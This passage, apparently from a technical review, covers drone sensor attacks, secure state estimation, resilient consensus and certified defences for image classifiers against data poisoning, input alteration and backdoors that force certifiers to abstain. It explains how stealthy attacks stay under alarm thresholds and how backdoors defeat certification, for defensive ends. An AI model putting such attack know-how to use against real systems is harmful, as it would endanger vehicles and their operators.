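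Attacks also need to be tested at more than one budget level. Giving the joint attacker the full budget for every kind of attack shows what happens when using one doesn't limit the others, as when two groups act at once or one tool is almost free. A single attacker with limited money may have to split it between attacks, and a run with each budget halved gives some idea of what that attacker could achieve. The number of runs grows quickly. Four kinds of attack have 16 combinations, counting no attack, and testing each kind at three strengths would raise that to 256. Testing no attack, every attack alone, every pair and the full set takes 12 conditions at one budget level, which is feasible in a simulator but expensive on a real drone. Testing pairs is more important than testing finer steps in strength, because only a joint run can show that two attacks reinforce each other.

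## Proofs about how many false sensors or teammates a system can tolerate

Suppose five sensors measure a drone's height and report 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 14 and 14 metres. If at most two are false, the height must be about 10 metres, because a height of 14 would mean that three were false. The median, 10.1, is therefore close to the true height. If an attacker takes over a third sensor and makes it report 14 as well, the readings become 9.9, 10.0, 14, 14 and 14, and the median is wrong. A more sophisticated rule wouldn't help, because the same five readings could come from a drone that really was at 14 metres, with two false sensors reporting about 10.

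This argument depends only on how many sensors are false, so it still holds if the attacker spoofs one with a radio signal and corrupts another through malware on the onboard network. A proof of this kind therefore directly covers combined attacks that together falsify no more than the permitted number of sensors and affect nothing else.

### From five height sensors to a moving vehicle

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, extended the count to systems that change over time. Their basic model is

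$$x(k+1) = A\,x(k), \qquad y(k) = C\,x(k) + a(k)$$

The state $x$ might contain a drone's position and speed, and the matrix $A$ describes how they change from one step to the next. $C$ has one row for each of the $p$ sensors and converts the state into readings. The attack $a(k)$ is zero for an unattacked sensor and can be any number for a false one. The defender knows $A$ and $C$ and that at most $q$ sensors are false, but not which ones. Working out the state under these conditions is called secure state estimation.

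Let $z$ be the difference between two possible states. The defender can recover the true state from $T$ steps of readings if and only if, for every nonzero $z$,

$$\bigl|\,\mathrm{supp}(Cz)\cup \mathrm{supp}(CAz)\cup\dots\cup \mathrm{supp}(CA^{T-1}z)\,\bigr| > 2q$$

where $\mathrm{supp}$ lists the sensors whose readings would differ. In words, every possible difference between two states must show up on more than $2q$ sensors.

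The number is $2q$ because an attacker who controls $q$ sensors can make two states indistinguishable if only $2q$ sensors read differently in them. The attacker makes half of those sensors report what they would report in the other state. Then $q$ of the readings match one state, $q$ match the other, and the rest match both. This attack fails if more than $2q$ sensors read differently in the two states. For both states to fit the data, each of those sensors would have to be false in one case or the other, but at most $q$ can be false in each case, which accounts for only $2q$.

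A difference can show up on at most $p$ sensors, so $q$ must be less than $p/2$. A system with five or six sensors can therefore tolerate at most two false ones. Fawzi and colleagues proved that almost all pairs of $A$ and $C$ reach this limit, and that collecting more steps of data than there are state variables never increases the number of false sensors the system can tolerate.

"Almost all" is a mathematical term here, and real vehicles can easily be exceptions because designers choose each sensor to measure something specific. One example is a drone that flies in a straight line with three position sensors and two speed sensors. If two possible flights differ in speed, all five sensors eventually give different readings, because the positions differ too. If the flights differ only in starting position, only the three position sensors give different readings, so the drone can tolerate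 one false sensor instead of two. Adding more speed sensors would not change this.

*Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) describes an equivalent condition that Shoukry and Tabuada introduced. A system is $s$-sparse observable if, after any $s$ sensors are removed, the remaining ones still determine the state. Exact recovery from $q$ false sensors requires $2q$-sparse observability. The drone in the example is 2-sparse observable, because at least one position sensor remains after any two sensors are removed, but it is not 3-sparse observable.

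The count also assumes that taking over one sensor doesn't give the attacker another. Suppose three of the five height sensors depend on the same satellite signal. Spoofing that signal corrupts all three, which is over the limit, and the median follows the false signal. Designers who know this can treat the three as one source, alongside the two independent sensors. A vote among 14, 9.9 and 10.0 gives the right height again, but with only three sources, an attacker who spoofs the satellite signal and falsifies one other sensor can defeat the vote. The $p$ in the limit is therefore the number of independent sources, and experiments are needed to determine how independent real sensors are.

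### What remains possible beyond the limit

Recovering the exact state takes more sensors than detecting that something is wrong or narrowing the state to a short list. The table combines results that *Sensor Attack Detection Method for Encrypted State Observers* (2025) and *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) summarise for linear systems without noise.

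| The state is still determined after removing | What the defender can learn with $q$ false sensors |
|---|---|
| Fewer than $q$ sensors | Possibly nothing reliable: an attack may be undetectable, and infinitely many states may fit |
| Any $q$ sensors | Whether the readings are consistent, and a finite list that contains the true state |
| Any $2q$ sensors | The true state |

If three of five height sensors are false, the defender can still see that the readings disagree and that the height is either about 10 or about 14 metres.

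Liu (2025), in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, claims to recover the state even when more than half the sensors are false. However, the central theorem guarantees only that the true state is on a finite list. In one example, two of three sensors are false, the list has three states, and nothing in the data shows which is right. Liu acknowledges this and proposes looking for a value that several subsets of sensors agree on. That works if the false sensors disagree with one another. If one spoofer makes three of five height sensors report 14, more sensors agree on the false value than on the true one.

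A system can still stay safe when it can only narrow its state to a list of possibilities. *Secure Safety Filter* considers a drone with two sensors for each horizontal position and velocity. If one of the two sensors for a position has a constant error, the drone can't tell which is right, so it keeps both possible positions. From the commands that are safe for every possible position, the filter then chooses the one closest to the intended command. For example, a drone that may be 1 metre or 5 metres from a fence approaches it as if the distance were 1 metre.

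The safety proof assumes that such a command always exists, which the researchers say is hard to verify in general. When no such command existed, they made the quadcopter stop and hover. An aircraft that needs forward speed to stay up would need a different fallback.

### Noise, and the search for the false sensors

Honest sensors also make errors, so the system can only estimate the true value to within a bounded error. For direct measurements, the bound is simple. If every honest height sensor is accurate to within 0.2 metres and at most two of the five are false, the median is also accurate to within 0.2 metres, because it either equals an honest reading or lies between two of them.

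In a moving system, the bound depends on how clearly the sensors distinguish one state from another. In *Secure Safety Filter*, noise expands each possible state into a region with a radius of at most

$$\frac{2\,d_{\max}\,\lVert A\rVert^{l}}{m}$$

Here $d_{\max}$ is the largest honest error, $l$ is the number of steps the software looks back, and $\lVert A\rVert$ is the largest factor by which an error can grow in one step. $m$ is the weakest response of the trusted sensors to a state difference of size 1. If $m$ is small, a little noise hides a large difference. For example, two position readings taken one second apart, each accurate to 1 metre, give a speed that could be wrong by 2 metres per second. A system can therefore pass the yes-or-no test for sparse observability and still have an error bound too large to be useful.

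If the noise has no upper limit, as in the usual bell-curve model, no finite number of readings can rule out a state with certainty. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, points out that a guarantee of permanent safety then has a failure rate, which a designer should publish with the guarantee.

Finding the false sensors can also require a lot of computation. The obvious method tries every subset that could be false and checks whether the remaining readings fit one state. With two false sensors out of five there are 10 subsets, but with 10 out of 40 there are about 848 million. In *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem*, Mao, Mitra and colleagues (2021) proved that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. They also found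 that some cases are easier. The eigenvalues of $A$ describe the system's basic patterns of change, and if at least $2q+1$ sensors can observe each one, the computing time grows only polynomially.

Fawzi and colleagues proposed a shortcut that looks for the state with the smallest total mismatch across all sensors, rather than the one that implies the fewest false sensors. Standard software can find this state quickly. For five identical height sensors, it is the median. But the shortcut can fail where the full search succeeds. Suppose four sensors report the height as 10 metres and a fifth reports it as a voltage, with 5 units per metre. The attacker changes the voltage from 50 to 70. A height of 10 metres leaves a mismatch of 20 on the fifth sensor, while a height of 14 leaves a mismatch of 4 on each of the other four, or 16 in total. The shortcut therefore returns 14, even though four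 of the five sensors agree on 10. Converting the voltage to metres fixes this example, but with several state variables there may be no scaling that works for every possible difference between two states.

Solver-based methods cover every combination of trusted sensors but avoid checking most of them individually. Liu describes a version in which one part chooses which sensors to trust and another checks their readings against the equations. If the second part finds that readings of 10.1 and 14 can't both be correct, the first skips every combination that includes both sensors. In the five-sensor example, one such conflict eliminates 3 of the 10 combinations. Later versions allow bounded noise. The worst case is still slow, but a small drone may not need the solver. With eight sensors and one of them false, there are only eight combinations to check.

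### Attacks that stay within the expected noise

A series of small false readings can push a drone off course without triggering an alarm, as in the earlier quadcopter simulations. Anand and colleagues define an attack as stealthy if the alarm's test statistic, calculated from the residual, stays at or below its threshold. The damage such an attack can do depends on the threshold, the filter and the vehicle's dynamics.

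Suppose that a drone has only one sensor for some quantity and the attacker controls it. Let $e$ be the error in the estimate, $r$ the residual, $K$ the filter's gain and $\lambda$ the factor by which the quantity changes on its own at each step. Ignoring noise,

$$e(k+1) = \lambda\,e(k) - K\,r(k), \qquad |r(k)| \le \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the alarm threshold. If $\lambda$ is less than 1, the error can never exceed $K\tau/(1-\lambda)$, assuming it starts at zero. With $K = 0.2$, $\tau = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.9$, the limit is 2. A drone's position has $\lambda = 1$, because nothing pulls the drone back to where it was. The attacker can then add 0.2 metres at every update, or 2 metres per second at ten updates a second, for as long as the attack lasts.

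Lowering the threshold reduces the damage but causes more false alarms. Another option is the CUSUM detector, one of several that Anand and colleagues list, which keeps a running total of the amount by which each residual exceeds a small allowance. With an allowance of 0.3 metres and an alarm at a total of 3, a constant residual of 1 metre raises the alarm after five updates. To stay hidden indefinitely, the attacker must keep the average residual at or below 0.3 metres, which slows the drift from 2 to 0.6 metres per second but still lets the error grow without limit.

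Independent honest sensors limit how far an attacker can shift the drone's position estimate. If the drone has five position sensors and at most two are false, the median reading is never off by more than the largest error among the honest sensors, however patient the attacker is.

### Drones that agree on a value

Similar counting arguments apply to fleets that work by consensus, where one compromised drone can mislead all the others. The weighted mean-subsequence-reduced (W-MSR) algorithm limits the damage by ignoring extreme values. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues presented it in *Consensus of Multi-Agent Networks in the Presence of Adversaries* (2012) and developed it further in a 2013 journal paper.

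Each drone allows for up to $f$ compromised neighbours. At every step, it discards the $f$ highest neighbour values above its own and the $f$ lowest below its own. If there are fewer than $f$ values on one side, it discards all the values on that side. It then averages the remaining values with its own. This method requires no information about which neighbours are compromised or what the rest of the network looks like.

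In a team of five drones that can all communicate, with $f = 1$, four honest drones start at 50, 52, 54 and 56 metres, and the fifth always reports 200. The drone at 52 discards 200 and 50, then averages 52, 54 and 56 to get 54. After one step with equal weights, the honest drones are at 53, 54, 54 and 54, and they converge on 54, although the average of their starting values was 53. The method guarantees only that the final value stays within the range of the honest starting values, so a compromised drone that reports something believable can still shift the result within that range.

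Whether W-MSR works depends on which drones communicate with each other. For example, eight drones might be split into two groups of four, with one group starting at 50 metres and the other at 100. Each drone communicates with all the others in its group and with one partner in the other group. With $f = 1$, each drone at 50 metres has three neighbours at 50 and one at 100, and discards the 100. The drones at 100 metres likewise discard the 50. No drone ever moves, even though none is compromised. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) uses a network of this type to show that having many links is not enough for W-MSR to work.

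Agreement depends on how much information reaches each group from outside. A network is $(2f+1)$-robust if, for any two groups with no members in common, at least one contains a drone with $2f+1$ or more neighbours outside its own group. This is enough for agreement when each honest drone has at most $f$ compromised neighbours. The eight drones fail the test for $f = 1$ because each has only one neighbour outside its group, rather than the required three. The five drones pass because the smaller of any two separate groups has at most two members, and each has at least three neighbours outside. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) reports that some networks that meet only the weaker requirement of $2f$ never reach agreement.

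A second condition applies when at most $f$ drones in the whole team are compromised and each of them sends the same false value to all its neighbours. For any two separate groups of drones, either every drone in one of the groups must have at least $f+1$ neighbours outside that group, or at least $f+1$ drones across the two groups must each have that many neighbours outside their own group. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) describes this condition as both necessary and sufficient. Five fully connected drones meet it with $f = 2$, and five height sensors can also tolerate two failures.

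Full connection requires many links in a large fleet, such as 190 for 20 drones. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) shows how to build networks with the greatest possible robustness and the fewest links, and confirms in simulation that W-MSR reaches agreement on them. But because moving drones lose and regain links, *Probabilistically Resilient Multi-Robot Informative Path Planning* (2022) could calculate only the probability that a team's network meets the condition.

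Faults may not be independent here either. A drone whose own altitude or position reading is false counts towards $f$ even if its software is working correctly, so a single satellite spoofer that reaches half the fleet can cause all the faults the proof allows. Agreeing on one number is also much simpler than planning with teammates that may be compromised.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Most of these proofs assume a known linear model, but a real quadcopter is nonlinear. *Secure Safety Filter* relies on the autopilot's inner loop to keep the drone stable and models only how the drone's horizontal speed follows commands. This simplification is reasonable while the inner loop works, but an attacker who also disturbs the gyroscope with sound could disrupt that loop, and the proof would no longer apply. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks*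 (2025) instead extends sparse observability to nonlinear systems, where the defender needs a working state estimator for each subset of sensors.

Al-Eryani found that an error of a fraction of a percent in a linear model could change the calculated number of tolerable false channels by a factor of three. Sparse observability depends on whether certain combinations of readings are exactly zero, and measured values almost never are. A difference that is invisible in the real system can therefore appear faintly visible in the fitted model, which makes the system look safer than it is. Al-Eryani recommends stating the smallest response that counts as visible.

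Fawzi and colleagues assume that the set of false sensors stays the same during the calculation. They argue that taking over a sensor is slow compared with the estimation, and that an attacker would have no reason to give one up. This argument is convincing for malware but less so for a beam of light or sound that the attacker can redirect. If a different set of $q$ sensors is false at each step, every sensor may be false at some point during the calculation. *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* (2025) allows the set to change at each step and doesn't assume a known statistical model. It puts a protective layer around an existing estimator, which can be a learned one, and the layer removes readings it identifies as false. The layer learns from data recorded without attacks, so an attacker who can also poison that data is outside the paper's threat model.

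Attacks on motors and other actuators are harder to fit into this theory because a false command changes the system's state as well as the sensor readings. A guarantee for two false sensors therefore doesn't cover one false sensor and one false motor command. Fawzi and colleagues extend some of their results to actuator attacks, but Ballotta and colleagues describe the literature on them as still relatively limited.

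Al-Eryani's preprint is the clearest attempt to include a learned component. A learned controller runs the system until a monitor determines that the state has left a trigger region and switches to a fallback controller. The proof allows the learned controller to do anything within its physical limits, including acting for the attacker, so the controller doesn't have to be verified. But the monitor depends on the sensors. The result assumes that there is no measurement noise and that the attacker can drive the system into the states that the sensors fail to distinguish. Under these assumptions, this kind of monitor guarantees safety against $q$ false channels if and only if the system is $2q$-sparse observable. Beyond that limit, the guarantee disappears abruptly rather than gradually weakening.

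The requirement is less strict if the monitor needs only part of the state. A drone that must stay above 5 metres needs to know its height, but not its heading. In Al-Eryani's simulated mobile-phone network with six cells, the tolerable number of false channels rose from one to two or three for some safety conditions but did not change for others. Channels that the attacker cannot influence help even more. In one configuration, three such channels raised the number from two to six because they determined the state on their own.

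Al-Eryani also simulated an attack beyond the limit. A monitor that acted on the attacker's preferred state never switched to the fallback, and the load deviation reached 52.9, when the safe maximum was 1. A monitor that considered every state consistent with the readings switched at step 13 and kept the peak deviation to 0.58. However, an attacker who pushes the system towards the trigger region can still force the switch at will. On a delivery drone, such an attacker could prevent all deliveries without being able to cause a crash.

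## Certificates for models trained on poisoned data and fed altered inputs

A neural network that finds landing pads has no known equation linking its answers to its training images, so the proofs about false sensors don't cover it. Most certificates for models that may have been poisoned rely on votes instead. If each change the attacker makes can shift only a small share of the votes, a large enough lead guarantees that the answer stays the same.

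### Votes over noisy copies and separate models

Randomized smoothing protects a model's input. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each and returns the answer that the model gives most often. If an attacker alters the image slightly, the noisy copies look much as they did before, so the vote can't shift far. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the leading answer gets a share $p$ of the votes, with $p$ above one half. The answer then stays the same for every alteration smaller than

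$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the limit is 0.64. On a 28 by 28 image with pixels from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the attacker could change one pixel by almost 0.64 or all 784 by almost 0.023. More noise would raise the limit if $p$ stayed the same, but it also makes the image harder to recognise, which lowers $p$.

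The software estimates $p$ from a sample of votes, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. The sample can also be large. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks*, report that randomized ablation, a version that hides random pixels instead of adding noise, runs the model up to 100,000 times to certify one answer.

Deep partition aggregation, which Levine and Feizi introduced, protects against changes to the training data. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of many separate parts, based only on the example's content. The operator trains one model on each part, and the models vote. Inserting or deleting an example changes one part, so it changes one model and at most one vote.

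If 30 models vote for the leading answer and 12 for the runner-up, the lead is 18. Each changed vote can take one from the leader and give it to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. Nine changes could bring the vote to 21 each, and if ties go to the leader, the answer stays the same. A tenth could overturn it. In general, the number of changes that cannot alter the result is

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{c_1 - c_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

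where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the two vote counts, and $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Replacing an example counts as a deletion and an insertion, which may affect two different models, so a certificate for nine changes covers only four replacements.

Each method protects against only one of the two attacks. Randomized smoothing doesn't account for how the model was trained, which is why Mehra and colleagues could shrink its certified limits by poisoning the training data. Deep partition aggregation protects against poisoning but assumes a clean input. Each of its models receives the whole input, so a sticker that fools one may fool them all, which is a common-mode failure. Combining the methods doesn't automatically produce a proof that covers both attacks, and only experiments can show whether they help or hinder each other in practice.

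### Dividing the features instead of the examples

Hammoudeh and Lowd start from a network of sensors in which each sensor supplies one feature (one column of the data table). An attacker who controls a sensor can falsify that feature in every training example and every later input. Every training example is then partly poisoned, whereas certificates like Levine and Feizi's usually cover poisoning in only a small share of examples, often less than 1%.

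Their method, feature partition aggregation, divides the columns instead of the rows. Each model receives its own set of features, during training and in use, and never sees the others. The proof has four steps:

1. The attacker alters one set of features in the training data, $A_{\text{train}}$, and another in the input, $A_{\text{input}}$. The values can change by any amount, in any number of examples.
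2. Each feature belongs to exactly one model, so the number of affected models is at most the number of features in $A_{\text{train}} \cup A_{\text{input}}$. A feature altered in both places counts once.
3. Every other model has the same training data and the same input as before. Training involves no uncontrolled randomness, so these models vote exactly as they would have without the attack.
4. Each affected model can cut the lead by at most two, so the formula for $r$ above applies, with features in place of examples. A vote of 30 to 12 is safe against nine altered features.

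This certificate covers an attacker who poisons the data, alters the input, or does both together, as a backdoor requires. A single limit $r$ applies to the total change across both.

The main assumption is that the training labels are correct. Every model is trained on all the labels, so a single false one could in principle change every vote. Hammoudeh and Lowd remove this assumption in an extension that also divides the examples among the models. Each label then reaches only one model, and $r$ limits the total number of altered features and labels, but each model is trained on far fewer examples. The main certificate also assumes that the attacker doesn't add examples, because a new example would reach every model.

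In a simple vote, votes for answers that finish third or lower don't help decide between the top two. In a run-off, the models first pick the top two answers, and then each model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. The run-off raised the median certified size from 11 to 13 pixels on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, and from 9 to 12 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The median is the size that half the test images' certificates reached or exceeded, counting misclassified images as having no certificate.

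The other two datasets, Weather and Ames, are tabular. A prediction counts as correct on Weather if it is within 3°C of the true temperature, and on Ames if it is within 15% of the house's price. The baseline in the table below is the better version of randomized ablation, which protects only against altered inputs.

| Dataset | Features | Largest median certificate | Accuracy at that setting | Randomized ablation: median certificate and accuracy | Feature partition's accuracy at ablation's certificate size |
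|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 1,024 pixels | 13 | 62.4% | 10, 64.7% | 75.0% |
| MNIST | 784 pixels | 12 | 87.2% | 10, 93.1% | 96.1% |
| Weather | 128 | 4 | 76.1% | 1, 75.2% | 85.3% |
| Ames | 352 | 3 | 65.5% | 1, 67.2% | 84.6% |

Hammoudeh and Lowd describe the added protection as causing essentially no loss of accuracy, which is fair in comparison with randomized ablation. But both methods are much less accurate than ordinary networks, which classify well over 90% of CIFAR10 images and about 98% of MNIST digits correctly. Larger certificates reduce accuracy further. On Ames, going from one certified feature to three lowers it by 19 points, and on CIFAR10, going from 10 pixels to 13 lowers it by almost 13 points.

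This is because each model receives only a small part of the input. The CIFAR10 ensemble had 115 models, so each one classified an image from about nine pixels spread across it. The models also can't learn how features in different sets interact. If high motor power is alarming only at low speed, a model needs both readings to learn that.

For CIFAR10, the researchers also certified 41.0% of predictions against any changes to 25 pixel positions in all 50,000 training images, or 1.25 million altered pixels. The 25 positions must be the same in every image, so the certificate doesn't cover an attacker who changes one pixel in each of 30 training images, at 30 different positions.

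The method seems better suited to instrument readings than to photographs. The proof counts affected models, so a designer could give every reading that depends on the satellite signal to the same model. A spoofer who falsified all those readings would then change only one vote, although the other models would have to work without satellite positions. The method is also fast, taking 7 milliseconds to certify a CIFAR10 prediction on a desktop computer. Randomized ablation took 5.4 seconds, which would be too slow for most decisions in flight.

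### Bounding every model that training could produce

*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) certifies a single model without a vote. The attacker may change every value in every training example and in the input, but only by a tiny amount, and cannot change the labels.

The software replaces each training value with an interval containing every value the attacker could have given it. During training, it computes the network's outputs, errors and weight updates as intervals. The final weights are also intervals, which together contain every model that the permitted poisoning could have produced. To certify an answer, the software feeds in an interval around the input and checks that every possible output gives the correct class. The proof covers poisoning and evasion together, and it holds with certainty, apart from rounding errors.

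Every training update widens the intervals. Suppose a weight lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and an update subtracts between 0.09 and 0.11. The result lies between 0.38 and 0.42, an interval twice as wide. In real training the extremes may never occur together, because the size of the step depends on the weight, but interval arithmetic ignores that connection. Training can break down once the intervals contain the best possible weights.

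The results are therefore modest. A three-layer network trained from scratch reached a certified accuracy of 75% on Two-Moons, a toy problem with two curved groups of points, and 60% on telling the digits 1 and 7 apart. Guessing would score about 50% on either task. The limit on each change was 0.001 for Two-Moons and 0.0001 for the digits. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the second limit is about a fortieth of one grey level in an ordinary image file. In a separate Two-Moons test with two-layer networks, average certified accuracy fell from 82% at a limit of 0.001 to 37% at 0.1.

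Starting from a network already trained on 100 trusted examples gave better results because it needed fewer updates. The method may therefore suit an operator who has a small clean dataset and wants to fine-tune a small model on data from elsewhere. Computing time is less of an obstacle, since training the digit network took about five times as long per pass through the data as ordinary training.

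### Four budgets at once

A more realistic poisoner changes a few examples noticeably and leaves the rest alone. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) gives this attacker four budgets: how many training examples are altered, how much each one's features change, how much its label changes, and how much the test input changes. The attacker may use all four together but can't add or remove examples. Each budget has its own unit, and the certificate describes a region of safe combinations instead of a single limit.

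The defence trains thousands of models, each on a small random sample of the training data, with noise added to the features and, if needed, the labels. It also adds noise to the input at prediction time, and the models vote on the output. Each sample leaves out most of the poisoned examples, and the noise partly masks the poison in the rest.

The proof measures how far an attack can shift the random mixture of bags, noise and input that produces the votes. An f-divergence is a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and there are many kinds. The simplest one gives a bound that can be worked out by hand. If a bag of $k$ examples contains $s$ altered ones with probability $P(s)$, no permitted attack can change an answer's share of the vote by more than

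$$\tau = \sum_{s=0}^{k} P(s)\left[\,2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{s\,\varepsilon_{\text{train}}^2 + \varepsilon_{\text{input}}^2}}{2\sigma}\right) - 1\right]$$

where the two $\varepsilon$ values are the largest permitted changes to a training example and to the input, and the labels are correct. The attack could take $\tau$ from the leader and give it to the runner-up, so the answer is safe if the lead is more than $2\tau$.

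With bags of 100 examples and noise with $\sigma = 1$, an attacker who alters 1% of the training examples, each by up to 1, can't overturn a lead of more than 58 percentage points. An attacker who alters only the input, by up to 0.5, can't overturn a lead of more than 39 points. Against both attacks together, the lead has to exceed 76 points. An answer that leads by 65 points is therefore certified against a one-of-several threat, where the attacker uses only one of the two attacks, but not against a combined attack. Rose and Oprea get tighter limits than these by using a family of divergences.

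Without the noise, the proof would have to assume that a single altered example can make a model vote any way the attacker likes. Here, about 63% of the bags contain at least one altered example, so no lead would be large enough for a certificate.

Rose and Oprea compared their method with RAB, an earlier defence against backdoors that adds noise to the entire training set without drawing bags. The test used the digits 1 and 7, and the attacker could change the input and each altered training example by up to 1. RAB certified no predictions once the attacker could alter more than 0.5% of the training examples, while the new method still certified over 45% of predictions when the attacker could alter 2%.

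But these changes are small, since a change of size 1 turns one pixel from black to white. On the full set of ten digits, the advantage over plain bagging was large at size 1 and had almost disappeared by size 2. Adding noise to the labels helped only in the two-class problems, because a model learns what an image shows only from its label.

The method also requires a lot of computation. For the digits, the researchers trained 10,000 small networks with two convolutional layers each, and for CIFAR10 they trained 1,000 networks of about 20 layers. They say the best balance between smaller bags and stronger noise is still poorly understood.

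### Forcing the model to abstain

Certificates can be computed while a system is running. If an answer has no certificate, the model abstains and a fallback takes over. This gives an attacker a new target, as Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz showed in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (2021), three years before *FullCert*. Their backdoor makes the model's answer fragile whenever the trigger is present, so the certifier can't certify the answer even if it is correct.

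In one experiment on MNIST, the attacker supplied the trained model, as a dishonest contractor might, with a backdoor triggered by a white patch of 4 by 4 pixels in the corner of the image. The model classified 98.7% of clean images and 98.6% of triggered images correctly, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor, even on images with the trigger. When the certificate had to cover changes of up to 0.05 to every pixel, the certifier succeeded on 94.1% of clean images but on none of the triggered ones. For the same kind of model without a backdoor, it succeeded on about 95% of both.

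An attacker who could only add poisoned examples, equal to 1% of the training data, did somewhat less damage. The share of triggered images with a certificate fell by up to 77 percentage points in the main experiments and by 85 points in a separate test. The largest drop, 95 points, came from the experiment in which the attacker controlled the training, although the paper's abstract links it to 1% poisoned data. Poisoning alone also made most answers to triggered images wrong, while accuracy on clean images barely changed.

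The attack also worked on German traffic signs. When training was designed to make certificates easier to obtain, the attack reduced the certified share of triggered signs from 83.0% to 40.8%, while the share for clean signs stayed at about 82%.

Some poisoned digit models kept nearly all their certificates. At the largest limit, the certifier still succeeded on 93.6% of triggered images, although models trained this way classified only 8.8% of them correctly on average. Such a certificate proves that small changes to the input won't alter the answer, but the answer can still be wrong. An operator who trusted those certificates would have been worse off than one whose model abstained.

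The damage from forced abstention depends on the fallback. If it costs $c_{\text{fallback}}$ each time and the model abstains on a share $a$ of inputs, the average cost is

$$c_{\text{total}} = c_{\text{model}} + a\,c_{\text{fallback}}$$

Suppose a fleet makes 100 landings an hour, and an operator needs two minutes to check each landing pad that the model can't certify. One operator can handle 30 checks an hour, which is enough if the model abstains on 5% of landings. If triggers raise that to 90%, the fleet needs three operators, and until the other two arrive, most of the drones must wait in the air or turn back.

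### How well the replies work

Lorenz and colleagues tried three existing backdoor defences on a poisoned digit model. Two of them search for signs that a trigger pushes inputs towards one class, and they found nothing because this backdoor has no target class. The third removes neurons that are inactive on clean data. Removing three-quarters of the neurons in one layer raised the certified share of triggered images from 15.6% to 38.0%, still far below the 90.8% for clean images. These detectors were designed for a different kind of backdoor, so the result doesn't rule out a better detector.

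The researchers also hoped for certificates that cover training. *FullCert* is a step toward this, but its tested limits are much too small to help here. The trigger changes black pixels by 1, which is 10,000 times the limit tested on the digits. The poison also uses false labels, which *FullCert*'s certificates don't cover.

They also suggested a guarantee on how often an attacker can force the system to abstain. Feature partition aggregation already offers a limited version of this. Once the models are trained, a trigger that covers $m$ pixels can change at most $m$ votes. With a simple vote, it therefore lowers the certificate by at most $m$ pixels, whatever the attacker did to the training data. If the system abstains when the certificate is below 5 pixels, no 16-pixel trigger can change an answer certified for 21 pixels or force the system to abstain on it. An operator can count such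 answers on clean images without knowing the trigger. But the median certificate on MNIST with a simple vote was 9 pixels, so for at least half the images this guarantee doesn't exclude abstention forced by a 16-pixel trigger.

The most dependable response is to build a fallback that can handle every input, not just the occasional difficult one. Lorenz and colleagues recommend this for any system that abstains. It limits the harm from both backdoors and attacks nobody has thought of, but it doesn't restore the lost performance. Al-Eryani's monitor, which an attacker can also force to switch, has the same weakness.

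It is still uncertain how far the objection applies to voting methods. The experiments tested attacks on certifiers that calculate bounds on a network's outputs. Lorenz and colleagues think similar backdoors would probably work against randomized smoothing, but they didn't test this.

### What the guarantees leave out

Many physical attacks don't fit any of these budgets. When sound shakes a camera, as in the triggered-patch attack described earlier, the blur changes nearly every pixel and may change every vote in a feature partition. A sticker covers more pixels as the camera gets closer, so it may start within the limit and exceed it a few seconds later. Even the plain white patch from the 2021 study has a size of 4 on a black background, while Rose and Oprea's tests on digits used an input budget of 1. A false reading from a single instrument is easier to cover, because it counts as one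 feature however wrong it is.

A certificate also applies to one answer at a time, but a drone acts on a long series of answers. If a model answers ten times a second and 5% of its answers have no certificate, it gives 30 unprotected answers every minute, and the attacker can wait for a useful one. A wrong answer may change where the drone flies and what its camera records next, which none of these proofs account for. Certificates for policies are meant to cover the whole sequence.

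Certifying large models is mostly impractical. In the 2021 study, a traffic-sign network with six convolutional layers had no certified answers at a limit of 0.01 per pixel, even without poison. Voting methods avoid calculating bounds inside the network, but they multiply the computation needed for training. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that certified defences against poisoning had not been evaluated on the full ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs, because training requires too much computation. Nobody is likely to train a thousand copies of a large vision-language model to certify one robot. An operator could instead take a large model from a supplier and train only a small final part with one of these methods, but the certificate would cover only that part, not a backdoor in the supplied model.

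## Experiments on image classifiers: whether defences against different attacks add up

Certificates cover only small changes and mostly small models, so most practical defences for image classifiers come without a proof. The best known is adversarial training, in which a model learns from images that the training software has altered to fool it. The trained model resists that kind of alteration fairly well. An operator also needs to know whether protection against a second kind can simply be added, and what happens if the attacker has also poisoned the training data.

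### Training against the worst alteration

Adversarial training looks for the model weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{x'\in B(x_i)} \ell\bigl(f_\theta(x'),\,y_i\bigr)$$

Here $x_i$ is a training image, $y_i$ is its label, $\ell$ measures the model's error, and $B(x_i)$ contains every permitted alteration of the image. The inner maximization selects the alteration that produces the largest error, and the outer minimization adjusts the model's weights to reduce that error. Software cannot check every alteration, so it searches for the worst one by projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD changes the image in small steps that each increase the error, and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the permitted range.

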